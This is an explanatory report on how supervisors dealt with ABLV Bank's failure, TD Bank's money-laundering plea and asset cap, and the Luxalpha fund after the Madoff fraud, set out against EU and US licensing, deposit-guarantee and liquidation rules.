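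On 18 February the ECB instructed the Latvian supervisor to forbid ABLV from paying its debts, and the freeze began at midnight. It was meant to stop the run while the bank raised cash. Under EU rules, deposits that remain unavailable for five days trigger a payout from the deposit guarantee, so the ECB had until the end of Friday, 23 February, to decide whether the bank could reopen.

The ECB counted only the cash it could confirm by 6 p.m. that day. This was too little to cover the withdrawals it expected once the freeze ended, so it found ABLV failing or likely to fail. The finding rested entirely on liquidity. ABLV had met its capital requirements at the end of 2017, and the ECB made no finding of its own on money laundering, though it noted that two other banks, VEF in 2005 and Banca Privada d'Andorra in 2015, had left the market after similar cases.

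ABLV thought it could have survived. It announced two days later that it had raised more than €1.36 billion in four business days, enough to cover 86% of its demand deposits, and that "political considerations" had kept it closed (ABLV Bank, 2018). Outsiders cannot easily check this against the ECB's view, because the ECB redacted most of the amounts in the version it published. Cover of 86%, though ample for a bank in normal times, was less reassuring for one whose customers had just learned of the American allegations and which would have had to resume paying out dollar deposits as soon as it reopened.

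### Why the EU did not step in

The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that decides whether to restructure a large failing bank in the euro area. On 23 February it decided not to restructure ABLV. It said that the bank performed no critical functions and that its failure was unlikely to significantly harm financial stability in Latvia, Luxembourg or elsewhere.

The board had been less certain in 2016, when it wrote in its plan for ABLV that resolution might be necessary, partly because the bank's guaranteed deposits exceeded what the Latvian guarantee fund could pay. On 20 February 2018, a week after the American notice, it adopted a new plan, in which it concluded that ordinary liquidation would work (Single Resolution Board, 2018). The board had already called for more analysis in the 2016 plan and had considered ordinary insolvency feasible if the bank failed because of damage to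 its reputation, so the change may have been less convenient than its timing makes it look.

National law now governed the liquidation. ABLV's shareholders applied for voluntary liquidation on 5 March, and the Latvian supervisor approved it on 12 June, according to a notice from ABLV Bank. The bank said that the decisions of the ECB and the board had forced the shareholders to apply. The ECB refused Versobank this kind of exit that same spring.

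| Date in 2018 | Step | What it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | US Treasury announces its proposal | In practice, access to dollars |
| 19 February | Latvian supervisor freezes payments on the ECB's instruction | Payments out of customers' accounts |
| 23 February | ECB finds the bank failing; Latvian supervisor declares deposits unavailable | Payments into customers' accounts, and so new deposits |
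| 12 June | Latvian supervisor approves self-liquidation | Any prospect of reopening |
| 11 July | ECB withdraws the licence | Legal status as a bank |

In February, only the Latvian supervisor directly ordered ABLV to stop anything, through its bans on payments. The American notice was a proposal, the ECB's finding was an assessment, and the board declined to act. ABLV had no banking business left by the time the ECB withdrew its licence.

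### How small depositors got their money

EU countries must guarantee deposits up to €100,000 per customer at each bank. The payout starts when the authority in charge of the guarantee declares that customers cannot access their deposits, whether or not the bank still has its licence. After the declaration of 23 February, the Latvian supervisor had until 7 March to begin payments, which started on 3 March.

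ABLV had 22,857 depositors with €487 million in guaranteed deposits, according to the Financial and Capital Market Commission's *Notification of unavailability of deposits at ABLV Bank AS* (2018). The Latvian guarantee fund did not have to pay them because ABLV still had enough liquid assets. The bank transferred €480 million to the supervisor's account to pay them, according to The Baltic Times' *Guaranteed compensation payments to ABLV Bank AS customers will start* (2018). Using the bank's own money also resolved the concern in the 2016 plan about the size of the fund.

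Customers collected the money through Citadele, another Latvian bank, and many were slow to claim it. Citadele's *Over the course of a month, Citadele has paid out state-guaranteed compensation* reports that almost 5,000 clients received €83 million in the first month, about a sixth of the total. Of these clients, 4,033 were Latvian residents or companies and 922 were foreign. Depositors generally had five years to apply, after which they lost their claim on the guarantee fund.

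The bank's subsidiary in Luxembourg had far fewer guaranteed deposits, less than €14 million according to the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial supervisor. The country's own guarantee fund repaid them.

### Why larger creditors are still waiting

Customers had to claim any money above €100,000 from the liquidators. By 18 September 2018, almost 3,300 creditors had lodged claims totalling slightly more than €2 billion, according to ABLV Bank's *98% of All Creditors' Claims already Lodged* (2018).

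ABLV's liquidators had to consider where each creditor's money came from, as well as whether the bank had enough assets to pay, which is the main question for creditors in an ordinary liquidation. According to Latvijas Banka's *Monitoring of ABLV Bank voluntary liquidation process*, the accounting firm EY drew up a method for detecting laundered money and sanctions breaches, and screens both the creditors and potential buyers of the bank's assets. The liquidators approved the method, and the central bank, which absorbed the Latvian supervisor in 2023, oversees the process. The authorities can pass suspicious cases to the police and prosecutors.

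Settling the claims has taken much longer than selling the assets. Baltic News' *ABLV Bank recovers more assets* puts the total recovered at €1.309 billion, of which the liquidators had collected about €749 million by the end of 2019. Outstanding claims stood at €866.3 million at the end of July 2025, according to the liquidators' report (ABLV Bank, 2025). At the end of March 2026, nearly eight years after the liquidation began, they still stood at €652.3 million (ABLV Bank, 2026), about a third of the original sum.

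The delay probably comes from screening, seizures and court cases, because the bank has enough money to pay its creditors. In March 2026 it had about €709 million in cash and balances at other banks, more than all the outstanding creditor claims. The total of those claims has fallen, but the monthly accounts do not show how much customers received, because they combine claims that the liquidators paid with claims that ended when a court confiscated the money. In March the liquidation cost €821,000, three-quarters of it for staff, while the liquidators recovered €659,000 in assets.

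These large balances support ABLV's 2018 statement that it had enough assets to repay everyone, but they do not show whether it could have turned those assets into cash quickly enough to survive a run.

Some creditors have lost their money to confiscation. The Baltic Times' *More than EUR 2.4 million in ABLV Bank declared as laundered* reports that a court confiscated more than €2.4 million from an individual's account after investigators found sham transactions designed to move the money away from its source. The state can confiscate money without waiting for a conviction. BB.lv's *The Court in Latvia Confiscated Nearly One Million Euros* (2026) reports a confiscation made before investigators had officially established the original crime, and adds that Latvia often uses separate confiscation proceedings while the main investigation continues.

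Creditors can win such cases. *€700,000 Released* (2026), a notice from Ellex, the law firm that represented the customer, reports that the Riga Regional Court found in February 2026 that about €700,000 in an ABLV account was not of criminal origin. The ruling came eight years after the payment freeze. For a customer with lawful money, that delay was a serious harm caused by the bank's closure, and the deposit guarantee reduced it only for the first €100,000.

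### Charges, a withdrawn notice and a judgment

In July 2022 Latvian prosecutors charged a shareholder and top managers of ABLV with laundering €2.1 billion through shell companies, according to OCCRP's *Latvian Prosecutors Charge Bankers with Laundering 2.1B Euro* (2022). The case covers May 2010 to February 2018 and has eight defendants, five of whom held senior positions at the bank. The Baltic Times' *Bernis and other former ABLV Bank managers charged with tax evasion* reports that the trial began in February 2023 and that the defendants have pleaded not guilty. The Latvian Ministry of Finance gives June 2023 as the start date. The charges closely match the American allegations but do not prove them.

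FinCEN withdrew its finding and its proposed rule on 27 September 2024, but wrote that the Latvian authorities had found evidence in the bank's records to support its view that ABLV's owners and senior managers were complicit. Its two main reasons for the withdrawal were that ABLV had lost its licence and was close to the end of a supervised liquidation, and that Latvia had tightened its rules, for example by banning most transactions with shell companies in April 2018. The first reason is somewhat circular, because the proposed ban had started the run that closed the bank, even though it never became law.

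ABLV also fought the EU's decisions in court, arguing that the Single Resolution Board had no power to adopt a formal decision not to rescue a bank. On 11 December 2025, almost eight years after the board's decision, the Court of Justice rejected this argument and dismissed the appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case-Law Digest December 2025*, 2026). A rescue needs the European Commission's endorsement because it involves choices about public policy and money. The board can decide on its own not to rescue a bank, because that decision commits no funds and imposes no measures on the bank. The Court added that national authorities need to know how the procedure ended.

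### The gap between failure and withdrawal

When the ECB found that ABLV was failing, the Single Resolution Board inferred that the bank could no longer be relied on to meet its obligations and that its licence would therefore have to be withdrawn. But no rule made the withdrawal automatic. The ECB made its finding under EU law, while whether and how to liquidate the bank was a matter of Latvian law.

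The EU test also covers banks that will soon be unable to pay, while a Latvian court can declare a bank insolvent only if it cannot adequately meet its obligations now or if its debts exceed its assets. A bank with plenty of capital but too little cash, like ABLV, may meet the EU test before the Latvian one.

The ECB found ABLV Bank and its Luxembourg subsidiary failing on the same day. On 9 March 2018, however, the Luxembourg court confirmed only a suspension of payments for the subsidiary and appointed new administrators to control its assets. The courts did not order its dissolution until 2019.

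A bank can keep its licence after a court has declared it insolvent. Under the Latvian law in force in 2018, a bank kept its licence, with restrictions, while the court considered an insolvency petition. An administrator then had a month to choose between bankruptcy and an attempt to restore the bank. PNB Banka kept its licence for five months after the court in Riga declared it insolvent, although the Latvian supervisor asked the ECB to withdraw it on the day of the ruling, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *PNB Banka AS împotriva Băncii Centrale Europene* (2025).

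The opposite problem can arise when a bank loses its licence but national law provides no ground for liquidating it. In Latvia, withdrawal led directly to liquidation only if it was made on certain listed grounds. A bank that lost its licence on other grounds could in principle have carried on as an ordinary company. It would still have owed its depositors money, but no liquidator would have been in charge of repaying them.

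The EU has since narrowed the gap with two directives. Directive (EU) 2019/879 requires member states to ensure that a failing bank is wound up in an orderly way under national law if the authorities decide not to resolve it. Directive (EU) 2024/1619, which followed a 2021 Commission proposal, made the finding that such a bank is failing a ground for withdrawing its licence. Member states had to apply it from January 2026. The supervisor can still choose not to withdraw the licence, and national insolvency law still determines how quickly customers get their money back.

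## TD Bank: why US supervisors capped a large bank instead of closing it

ABLV, Versobank and Trasta Komercbanka were small enough for the authorities to close without much risk to other banks. TD Bank, N.A., the US retail arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money. Since 1992, US law has provided for a hearing on whether a bank convicted of money laundering should keep its charter, but TD never faced one, and its supervisor capped the bank's size instead. Two years later, TD's US profits are growing and it plans to open 100 branches.

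### Taking away a charter or deposit insurance

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks, including TD Bank. State authorities charter other banks. The FDIC insures deposits at almost all banks of both kinds, normally up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. The authorities can therefore end a bank's business by taking away its charter or its insurance.

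The oldest of these powers goes back to the National Bank Act of 1864. Under section 93(a) of the U.S. Code (*Violation of provisions of chapter*), a national bank forfeits its charter if its directors knowingly break national banking law or let its staff do so. Before the charter is forfeited, the Comptroller must sue the bank and prove the violation in federal court. The ECB, by contrast, withdraws the licence first and defends the decision in court afterwards.

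Congress added another procedure for revoking bank charters in 1992, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank alleged to have served Saddam Hussein and the Medellín cartel. Representative Frank Annunzio's bill would have forced regulators to revoke the charter of any federally chartered bank convicted of money laundering, according to BankersOnline's *Update...Bank Security Act..."Death Penalty Law"*. The act that Congress passed only requires them to consider revocation.

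| Power | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Charter forfeiture, 12 USC 93(a) | Directors knowingly break national banking law or permit it | The Comptroller may sue, and a court decides |
| Charter hearing, 12 USC 93(d) | A national bank's conviction under 18 USC 1956 or 1957 | The Comptroller must give notice and schedule a hearing |
| Charter hearing, 12 USC 93(d) | A national bank's conviction under 31 USC 5322 or 5324 | The Comptroller may do the same |
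| End of deposit insurance, 12 USC 1818(w) | A state-chartered bank's conviction for any of these offences | The FDIC must or may start proceedings, depending on the offence |
| End of deposit insurance, 12 USC 1818(a)(2) | Unsafe or unsound practices, or breaches of law | The FDIC may start proceedings |

Sections 1956 and 1957 cover money laundering and dealing in its proceeds. Sections 5322 and 5324 cover criminal breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report large cash transactions and keep controls against laundering.

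Even after a mandatory hearing, the bank may keep its charter. The Comptroller must consider how far directors and senior executives knew of the offence or took part in it, and whether it happened despite policies meant to prevent it. The Comptroller must also consider the bank's cooperation with investigators, any controls it has added since, and how far closure would threaten the local community's interest in adequate deposit and credit services.

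Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FDIC's board, stressed in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors* that size is not on the list. It matters indirectly through the last factor, though not always to a large bank's advantage. The only bank in a rural county may be harder to replace than one of a dozen in a big city.

Losing deposit insurance is slower than losing a charter but probably just as final for a retail bank. Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years, which gives customers time to move their money, but new deposits are uninsured. The FDIC can also choose a milder measure, and Chopra gives the example of a ban on new insured accounts.

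### How US banks usually close

US banks usually close because they run out of money or capital. The authority that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC tries to have a buyer ready for the deposits and some of the assets, often over a weekend, so the branches can reopen on Monday under another name. Insured customers lose nothing. Customers with more than the insured amount may have to wait for the receiver to sell the remaining assets, and shareholders usually lose their entire investment.

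Silicon Valley Bank, which had assets of about $209 billion, closed before the FDIC could find a buyer. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday, 9 March 2023, and California's bank supervisor closed the bank the next day. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, but on Sunday the federal authorities announced that they would protect all deposits because they feared runs on other banks. The FDIC moved the business into a temporary bank it controlled, and First Citizens Bank agreed to buy it two weeks later. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

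A solvent bank can also be put into receivership. According to a summary of the *Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act*, the FDIC may take over an institution once the Attorney General has notified the FDIC of the institution's conviction for certain money-laundering offences. US authorities could therefore legally have closed and sold a bank like TD if they had obtained a conviction for one of those offences.

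### What TD admitted

For almost ten years TD Bank ran controls against money laundering that its senior executives knew were inadequate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the executives put a "flat cost paradigm", which kept spending level from year to year, ahead of compliance. From 2014 to 2022 the bank added no new scenarios to the software that looks for suspicious transactions. It also excluded most cheques and all domestic automated clearing house payments, a common type of electronic transfer, from monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

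Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. A prosecutor told the court that the leader of one network, known as "David", chose TD because its policies were by far the most permissive (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Sentence* transcript, 2024). David's network laundered about $470 million, and he gave bank employees gift cards. In another scheme, five employees took payments to open accounts and help move $39 million to Colombia.

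The bank also filed 564 inaccurate reports on cash transactions worth more than $412 million, leaving out a person it knew was carrying out the transactions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) records that the OCC and FinCEN had already acted against the bank's weak controls in 2013.

The bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, forfeit $452 million, serve five years' probation and accept an independent monitor for three years. Its parent, TD Bank US Holding Company, pleaded guilty to two breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine.

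In a December 2024 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the U.S. Department of Justice said it had fined the parent by the day for the first time, at the statutory maximum of $500,000 for each of 3,587 days. That comes to about $1.79 billion, but the agreed fine was a fifth lower, probably because prosecutors gave a 20% discount for cooperation. With the regulators' penalties, including $450 million from the OCC, TD had to pay about $3.09 billion.

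### Why the plea did not lead to a charter hearing

TD fell outside the 1992 procedure because of the charge it pleaded guilty to. The Comptroller must hold a hearing after a conviction under section 1956 or 1957, but the bank pleaded guilty under section 371 of Title 18, the general federal conspiracy law, even though one of the conspiracy's three aims was to launder money in breach of section 1956. The other two were failing to maintain adequate controls and filing inaccurate reports.

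The optional hearing did not apply either. It requires a national bank to be convicted under section 5322 or 5324, and prosecutors brought those charges against the holding company, which has no bank charter to revoke. In an October letter to the Justice Department, Warren (2024) called these decisions "absurd legal gymnastics" because the violations all took place within the bank.

Instead of using section 371, prosecutors could have charged TD with conspiracy to launder money under section 1956(h), which is part of the section that triggers a hearing. TD might then have refused to plead guilty, and a trial would have been slower and less certain. This may explain why prosecutors preferred section 371, but it also means the bank's charter was probably at stake in the negotiations.

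The Justice Department told Warren in a letter that it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Canada's banking supervisor before deciding on the charges. Its prosecutors must consider harm to employees, shareholders and the public, and whether regulatory remedies are adequate. The department said it had applied the law to the facts, but gave no specific reason for charging the bank only with conspiracy. The letter shows that officials discussed the case with the OCC, which would have had to hold a hearing, but does not prove that they set out to avoid one.

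No court tested that choice. Judge Esther Salas said she had never rejected an agreed sentence of this kind since joining the bench in 2011, because the parties knew the evidence better than she did.

TD would not necessarily have lost its charter at a hearing, although several statutory factors were against it. Senior executives knew about the failures, and the controls that looked adequate on paper had fundamental flaws. TD cooperated, but did not tell prosecutors about a well-known monitoring gap dating back to at least 2008. It had started to improve its controls but had not finished or fully tested the improvements. Its best argument would have been that revocation would harm the communities that used its branches.

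The charge also did not affect the FDIC's general power over deposit insurance. That power does not require a conviction, and the OCC had found that TD "recklessly engaged in unsafe or unsound practices". Chopra had proposed in a discussion draft, *FDIC Enforcement Policy*, that the FDIC start insurance proceedings whenever a bank was convicted of an offence related to money laundering, even one not on the 1992 list. The FDIC did not start such proceedings against TD.

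### The cap and the threat behind it

The OCC has limited TD's growth until the bank corrects its faults. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) bars the combined assets of TD Bank, N.A. and its sister bank, TD Bank USA, N.A., from exceeding their level on 30 September 2024. The limit applies to the average of two successive quarters, so a brief rise does not necessarily breach it. The OCC may suspend the limit in unusual circumstances.

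If TD misses its deadline to comply with the order, the OCC may make it cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year it fails to comply. Five full cuts would leave the bank about 30% smaller. These cuts give the OCC a series of steps short of closure, which a single fine or an all-or-nothing charter hearing does not.

The order also requires TD to get the OCC's clearance before it opens a branch, enters a new market or offers certain new products. Before TD pays a dividend, its board must certify that the bank has put enough money and staff into fixing its controls. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that an independent party must search past transactions for suspicious activity the bank never reported, and that the OCC can impose further penalties based on the results.

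The cap is probably still in force. It lasts until TD complies with all the actionable parts of the order and the OCC ends it, and TD has not finished the work. Chief executive Raymond Chun said on 3 December 2026 that he was confident of completing management's planned corrections in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). TD spent US$561 million on the remediation programme in 2026 and expects to spend US$350 million to US$400 million in 2027.

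The limit has not stopped the bank from earning more. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reports that quarterly profits in TD's US division are growing rapidly. A bank can raise its profits while staying the same size, either by replacing less profitable assets with more profitable ones or by charging more fees. TD wants to open its 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, but needs regulators' approval.

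### Wells Fargo's seven years

The only earlier cap of this kind was on Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve imposed it in February 2018, after scandals that included employees opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap limited the whole company's assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until the bank improved its governance and risk controls. The Fed lifted it in June 2025.

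The Fed's cap covered all of Wells Fargo, while the OCC's covers only TD's two US banks. TD executives said the group could rely on its Wall Street and Canadian operations in the meantime, according to American Banker. That makes TD's cap easier for the parent to live with. But the OCC can punish delay with yearly cuts, which the Fed's order did not include.

Wells Fargo's experience shows that a capped bank can satisfy its supervisor and return to normal, which a bank in liquidation cannot. It is weaker evidence that caps work quickly, because the cap lasted seven years, a long time for customers to deal with a bank whose controls the supervisor considers inadequate. The cap also became a problem for borrowers during the pandemic, so in April 2020 the Fed relaxed it to let Wells Fargo make more emergency loans to small businesses.

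### Are large banks exempt from revocation?

American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD* reported in October 2024 that regulators had never used their power to revoke a bank's charter under the 1992 provisions. There is also no known case of a bank losing its deposit insurance under them. Prosecutors and banks have settled major cases in ways that avoided a mandatory hearing. The earlier examples below come from American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* (2024).

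| Bank | Outcome | Why no hearing was mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs National Bank, 2005 | Guilty plea to a Bank Secrecy Act crime, after PNC had agreed to buy the bank | The offence allowed a hearing but did not require one |
| HSBC, 2012 | Deferred prosecution and a $1.9 billion penalty | No conviction |
| U.S. Bancorp, 2018 | Deferred prosecution | No conviction |
| TD Bank, 2024 | Guilty plea to conspiracy | The conspiracy charge was not on the list |

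In a deferred prosecution, the authorities agree to drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. Riggs had another way to avoid closure, because the law protects a buyer that acquires a convicted bank in good faith.

These cases could mean that size protects a bank, or that supervisors are generally reluctant to revoke charters for money laundering. The record fits both explanations equally well, because supervisors have not used that power against small banks either. Size does not protect a bank that cannot pay what it owes. Silicon Valley Bank was among the country's 20 largest when it closed. In the month of TD's plea, the OCC also closed the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small Oklahoma lender, after finding false records and depleted capital.

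US supervisors close insolvent banks of almost any size, with exceptional protection for depositors if necessary, but they have not used the 1992 law to close a solvent bank for its crimes. This exemption is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, but it still matters for a large, profitable bank, which is unlikely to fear insolvency and so has less reason to fear closure.

A serious argument for this restraint is that closing a solvent bank of TD's size would interrupt its customers' payments and credit, and the FDIC would need a very large buyer. Just starting the procedure could do much of the damage. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, told American Banker that a hearing would be very disruptive for "a bank of any consequence" and could affect the wider economy. ABLV, for example, lost its depositors after the US Treasury had only proposed a measure against it. A public notice that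 the Comptroller intended to terminate TD's charter might have started a run before anyone had heard the evidence.

Chopra answers that proceedings can end in restrictions rather than closure. This is legally correct, but depositors with uninsured money have no reason to wait for the outcome. The OCC could reduce the risk of a run by arranging a buyer or guaranteeing deposits in advance, though both would be difficult for a large bank and a guarantee could be expensive for the insurance fund.

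David Weber, a former enforcement official at the OCC, the FDIC and the SEC, does not accept the argument. He called the record on revocation "kind of outrageous" and blamed the fear of putting people out of work. The restraint also weakens deterrence, because a bank that expects prosecutors to choose a charge that spares its charter only has to plan for a fine and a cap.

### Does a cap achieve more at less cost?

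The cap is clearly gentler on customers than closure because they keep their accounts. The bank's owners bear most of the cost through fines, compliance spending and lost growth. Unlike a fine, a cap keeps costing the bank money until it complies. TD's spending of more than half a billion dollars in one year suggests that the cap puts real pressure on the bank, although the plea agreement and the monitor also require it to improve.

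It is hard to say whether a cap achieves more than revocation would. Supervisors have used a cap twice, one of those cases is unfinished, and they have never revoked the charter of a comparable large bank for misconduct. Revocation would have stopped money laundering through TD, but some of the criminals might have moved to another bank with weak controls. The cap gives TD a reason to fix its controls, and the OCC can check the result.

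The cap may be less effective as a warning to other banks. Warren fears that they will treat penalties as a cost of doing business as long as top executives go unpunished. By December 2024 the Justice Department had prosecuted more than two dozen people over the laundering schemes, but only two worked for TD. The bank had withheld about $2 million in employees' pay and expected to withhold up to $5.5 million more. These sums are small compared with the $3.09 billion penalty, which falls mostly on shareholders who had no part in running the bank.

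A cap also depends on a supervisor willing to impose it and keep it in place for years. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). TD's failures were in compliance, and it stayed profitable enough to pay for them. Examiners who concentrate on a bank's finances may take longer to notice similar failures at another bank.

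## Luxalpha: what happens to investors when a fund or its manager loses authorisation

A bank that loses its licence still owes its customers their money, and they depend on the bank or an insurer to pay it. Investors in a fund instead own shares in a pool of assets. A manager decides what to buy and sell, and a separate firm, the depositary, holds the assets. In principle, the manager can therefore lose its licence without the investors losing their money.

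Luxalpha, a Luxembourg fund worth $1.4 billion on paper, had a manager and a depositary. But the depositary had passed nearly all the assets to Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In February 2009 Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, withdrew the fund's own authorisation, not a management company's. Lawsuits over the money were still going on in 2026.

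### How a fund keeps its assets away from its manager

Some funds are companies with shareholders, and others are pools set up by contract, whose investors hold units. In both cases the manager gives instructions and earns a fee but does not own the assets. The depositary, usually a bank, keeps the securities, monitors the cash and checks that the manager's instructions comply with the law and the fund's own rules. An administrator calculates the net asset value, which sets the price at which investors buy and redeem shares or units.

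Suppose a fund keeps €100 million of listed shares with a depositary, and the fund's manager loses its licence or goes bankrupt. The manager's creditors have no claim on those shares, and the depositary can take instructions from a new manager. Investors may lose something during the handover, because nobody is managing the portfolio and the fund may suspend redemptions, but they still own the shares.

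This protection depends on the depositary controlling the assets, or at least knowing where they are. Otherwise, the assets behind the investors' shares may not exist.

### When an EU manager can lose its authorisation

The EU has two main laws on fund managers. The UCITS Directive covers managers of retail funds, which EU law calls undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities (UCITS). The Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive, *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011), covers managers of most other funds, such as hedge funds and property funds.

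Article 11 of the alternative funds directive lets the authorities of a manager's home country withdraw its authorisation. Several grounds are the same as for banks: not using the authorisation, giving it up, making false statements, and no longer meeting the conditions for it. The authorities may also act if the manager breaches the capital rules for managers that also run individual clients' portfolios, or if it seriously or systematically breaches the directive, so a single serious breach can be enough.

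Article 7 of the UCITS Directive has nearly the same list and permits withdrawal only on those grounds, though national law can add more, as it can for banks. The alternative funds directive gives national lawmakers somewhat less room, because it lets them add grounds only for matters outside its scope.

The ECB has no part in these decisions. In Luxembourg the CSSF both supervises the managers and withdraws their authorisation. If a retail fund and its manager are in different member states, the manager's supervisor must consult the fund's supervisor before withdrawing the manager's authorisation. Article 49 of the alternative funds directive requires the authority to give the manager written reasons and gives the manager a right to appeal in court.

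### Finding a new manager or closing the fund

A retail fund also needs its own authorisation. The supervisor approves the fund's rules, manager and depositary, and must approve any replacement of the manager or depositary. Under the Luxembourg rules that applied to Luxalpha, shareholders also had to receive at least 30 days' notice of a new manager. Those who objected could redeem their shares without a fee during that time, according to Luxalpha SICAV's *Summons Before the District Court of and in Luxembourg* (2009), the writ the fund's liquidators used to sue its service providers.

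A fund can therefore continue after its manager loses its licence if another firm is willing to take over. Otherwise, the fund has to sell its assets and liquidate. This may be quick if the fund holds listed shares, but it can take years if it owns buildings or private loans, and a forced sale may lower the price.

A fund that loses its own authorisation cannot solve the problem by hiring a new manager. A fund may lose its authorisation even if nothing is wrong with its investments, for example because its depositary and administrator have terminated their contracts.

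### How the CSSF removed Luxalpha

US agents arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008. A French management company that held Luxalpha shares for one of its own funds asked for its money the next day, but Luxalpha never paid.

On 3 February 2009 the CSSF withdrew Luxalpha's authorisation, which removed the fund from the official list of Luxembourg funds. According to the CSSF's *Withdrawal of Luxalpha Sicav from the official list* (2009), the fund no longer complied with all the rules on the organisation and operation of Luxembourg funds, but the notice does not list the breaches. The CSSF acted under Article 94(2) of a Luxembourg law of 2002, because both of today's directives came later.

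The decision immediately suspended all payments by the fund and prohibited everything except protective measures. The withdrawal would become final only if a month passed without an appeal, and the CSSF could not ask a court to liquidate the fund until it was final. Luxalpha therefore had slightly more protection than Trasta Komercbanka, whose licence ended on the evening the ECB notified the bank.

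Nobody appealed, and the Luxembourg District Court ordered the liquidation on 2 April. The CSSF's *Judicial winding-up of Luxalpha SICAV* (2009) explains that the court appointed two liquidators to represent the company, its investors and its creditors. As shareholders, the investors would share whatever remained after the creditors were paid. They did not need to file claims, and the liquidators had to call them to a meeting at least once a year.

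The liquidators could also sue the people and firms responsible for the fund. This was probably the most useful result of the withdrawal for investors, because UBS, the Swiss bank that had helped create Luxalpha and supplied most of its board, was an obvious defendant. Unlike Trasta's liquidator, Luxalpha's liquidators had no conflict of interest, and when they sued in December 2009, they included even the CSSF among the defendants.

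The CSSF took the same two steps against a second fund that also had UBS (Luxembourg) as its depositary (*Withdrawal of the Sicav Luxembourg Investment Fund from the official list*, 2009).

### Why the separation failed

UBS and Access, an investment group that marketed funds investing with Madoff, set up Luxalpha in February 2004. According to the liquidators' writ, the fund's actual structure differed from the one in its prospectus. The liquidators were suing for damages, so the writ gives their side of the case, and they warned that their information might be incomplete.

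| Task | Firm named in the prospectus | What happened, according to the liquidators |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the portfolio | UBS (Luxembourg) until August 2006, another UBS company until November 2008, then an Access company | Madoff's firm managed nearly all the assets throughout |
| Holding the assets | UBS (Luxembourg) | UBS passed them to Madoff's firm under a sub-custody agreement |
| Calculating the share price | UBS Fund Services | It relied on the depositary's statements, which came from Madoff's firm |

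At first, even Luxalpha's official structure did not separate the roles of manager and depositary. The CSSF's approval took effect on 11 February 2004, two days before the cutoff for existing funds to stay under older rules for up to three years. Those rules allowed UBS (Luxembourg) to hold both roles. When Luxalpha moved to the new rules in August 2006, another UBS company became the manager. UBS (Luxembourg) promised to cover that company's losses from work it had delegated at UBS's request.

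Luxalpha changed its official manager again on 17 November 2008, less than a month before Madoff's arrest. Shareholders received a notice each time, but Madoff kept the assets and the power to trade them. Withdrawing any official manager's licence would not have protected shareholders, because its replacement would have taken over the same arrangement.

Madoff admitted that for many years he had not invested his clients' money. His staff looked up past share prices, made up trades that would have produced the returns he wanted, and sent the paperwork to clients. According to the writ, UBS passed these figures to the administrator without checking them. Luxalpha reported steady annual returns of 7.8% to 10.25%, and its stated assets had reached $1,409,377,821.50 by the day it got its last manager. This sum is a poor measure of investors' losses because it includes profits that Madoff invented.

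Accounts differ on whether the CSSF could have noticed. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee winding up Madoff's firm, alleges that UBS left Madoff out when it told the CSSF who held and managed the assets (Picard (2022), in *Second Amended Complaint*). He also claims that an earlier Access fund, Oreades, closed because its sponsor would no longer run a fund that broke EU rules, and that Luxalpha replaced it without correcting the problem. Luxalpha's liquidators wrote in 2009 that Oreades had closed for reasons unrelated to Madoff. In December 2022, a US court refused to dismiss the claims against UBS, but that ruling does not establish that Picard's account is true.

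### What the depositary owed

The CSSF treated the depositary, UBS (Luxembourg), more leniently than the fund. On 25 February 2009 it found that the bank had done its due diligence poorly and called this a serious breach of a depositary's supervisory duty (CSSF's *The Madoff case* (2009)). It gave the bank three months to put in place the staff, systems and internal rules the job required, and reserved the right to take further measures if the bank failed. UBS submitted its final report on the improvements in May, according to a follow-up notice, also titled *The Madoff case* (2009).

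In the February notice, the CSSF said that a depositary stays responsible for monitoring assets it has passed to someone else, and must know at all times how they are invested and where they are. The CSSF said UBS would have to pay damages for breaches of this duty unless there was a valid contract clause or court ruling to the contrary. Investors therefore still had to find someone who could win those damages in court.

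A French management company sued Luxalpha's depositary, official managers, auditor and former directors. In July 2014 the Luxembourg Court of Appeal largely confirmed an earlier ruling against the company. The court held that shareholders had no direct claim against the depositary, because the fall in the value of their shares only reflected the fund's own loss (Arendt & Medernach, *Madoff fraud*, 2014). The fund had to sue for that loss through its liquidators. The court did admit the company's separate claim for lost management fees, because the company itself had suffered that loss.

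This rule prevents thousands of investors from competing for the same compensation and stops those who sue first from getting more than their share. But it also makes everyone wait for one lawsuit. Swissinfo's headline *UBS cleared in Madoff case* overstated the first ruling, since the court had decided who could sue, not whether UBS was at fault.

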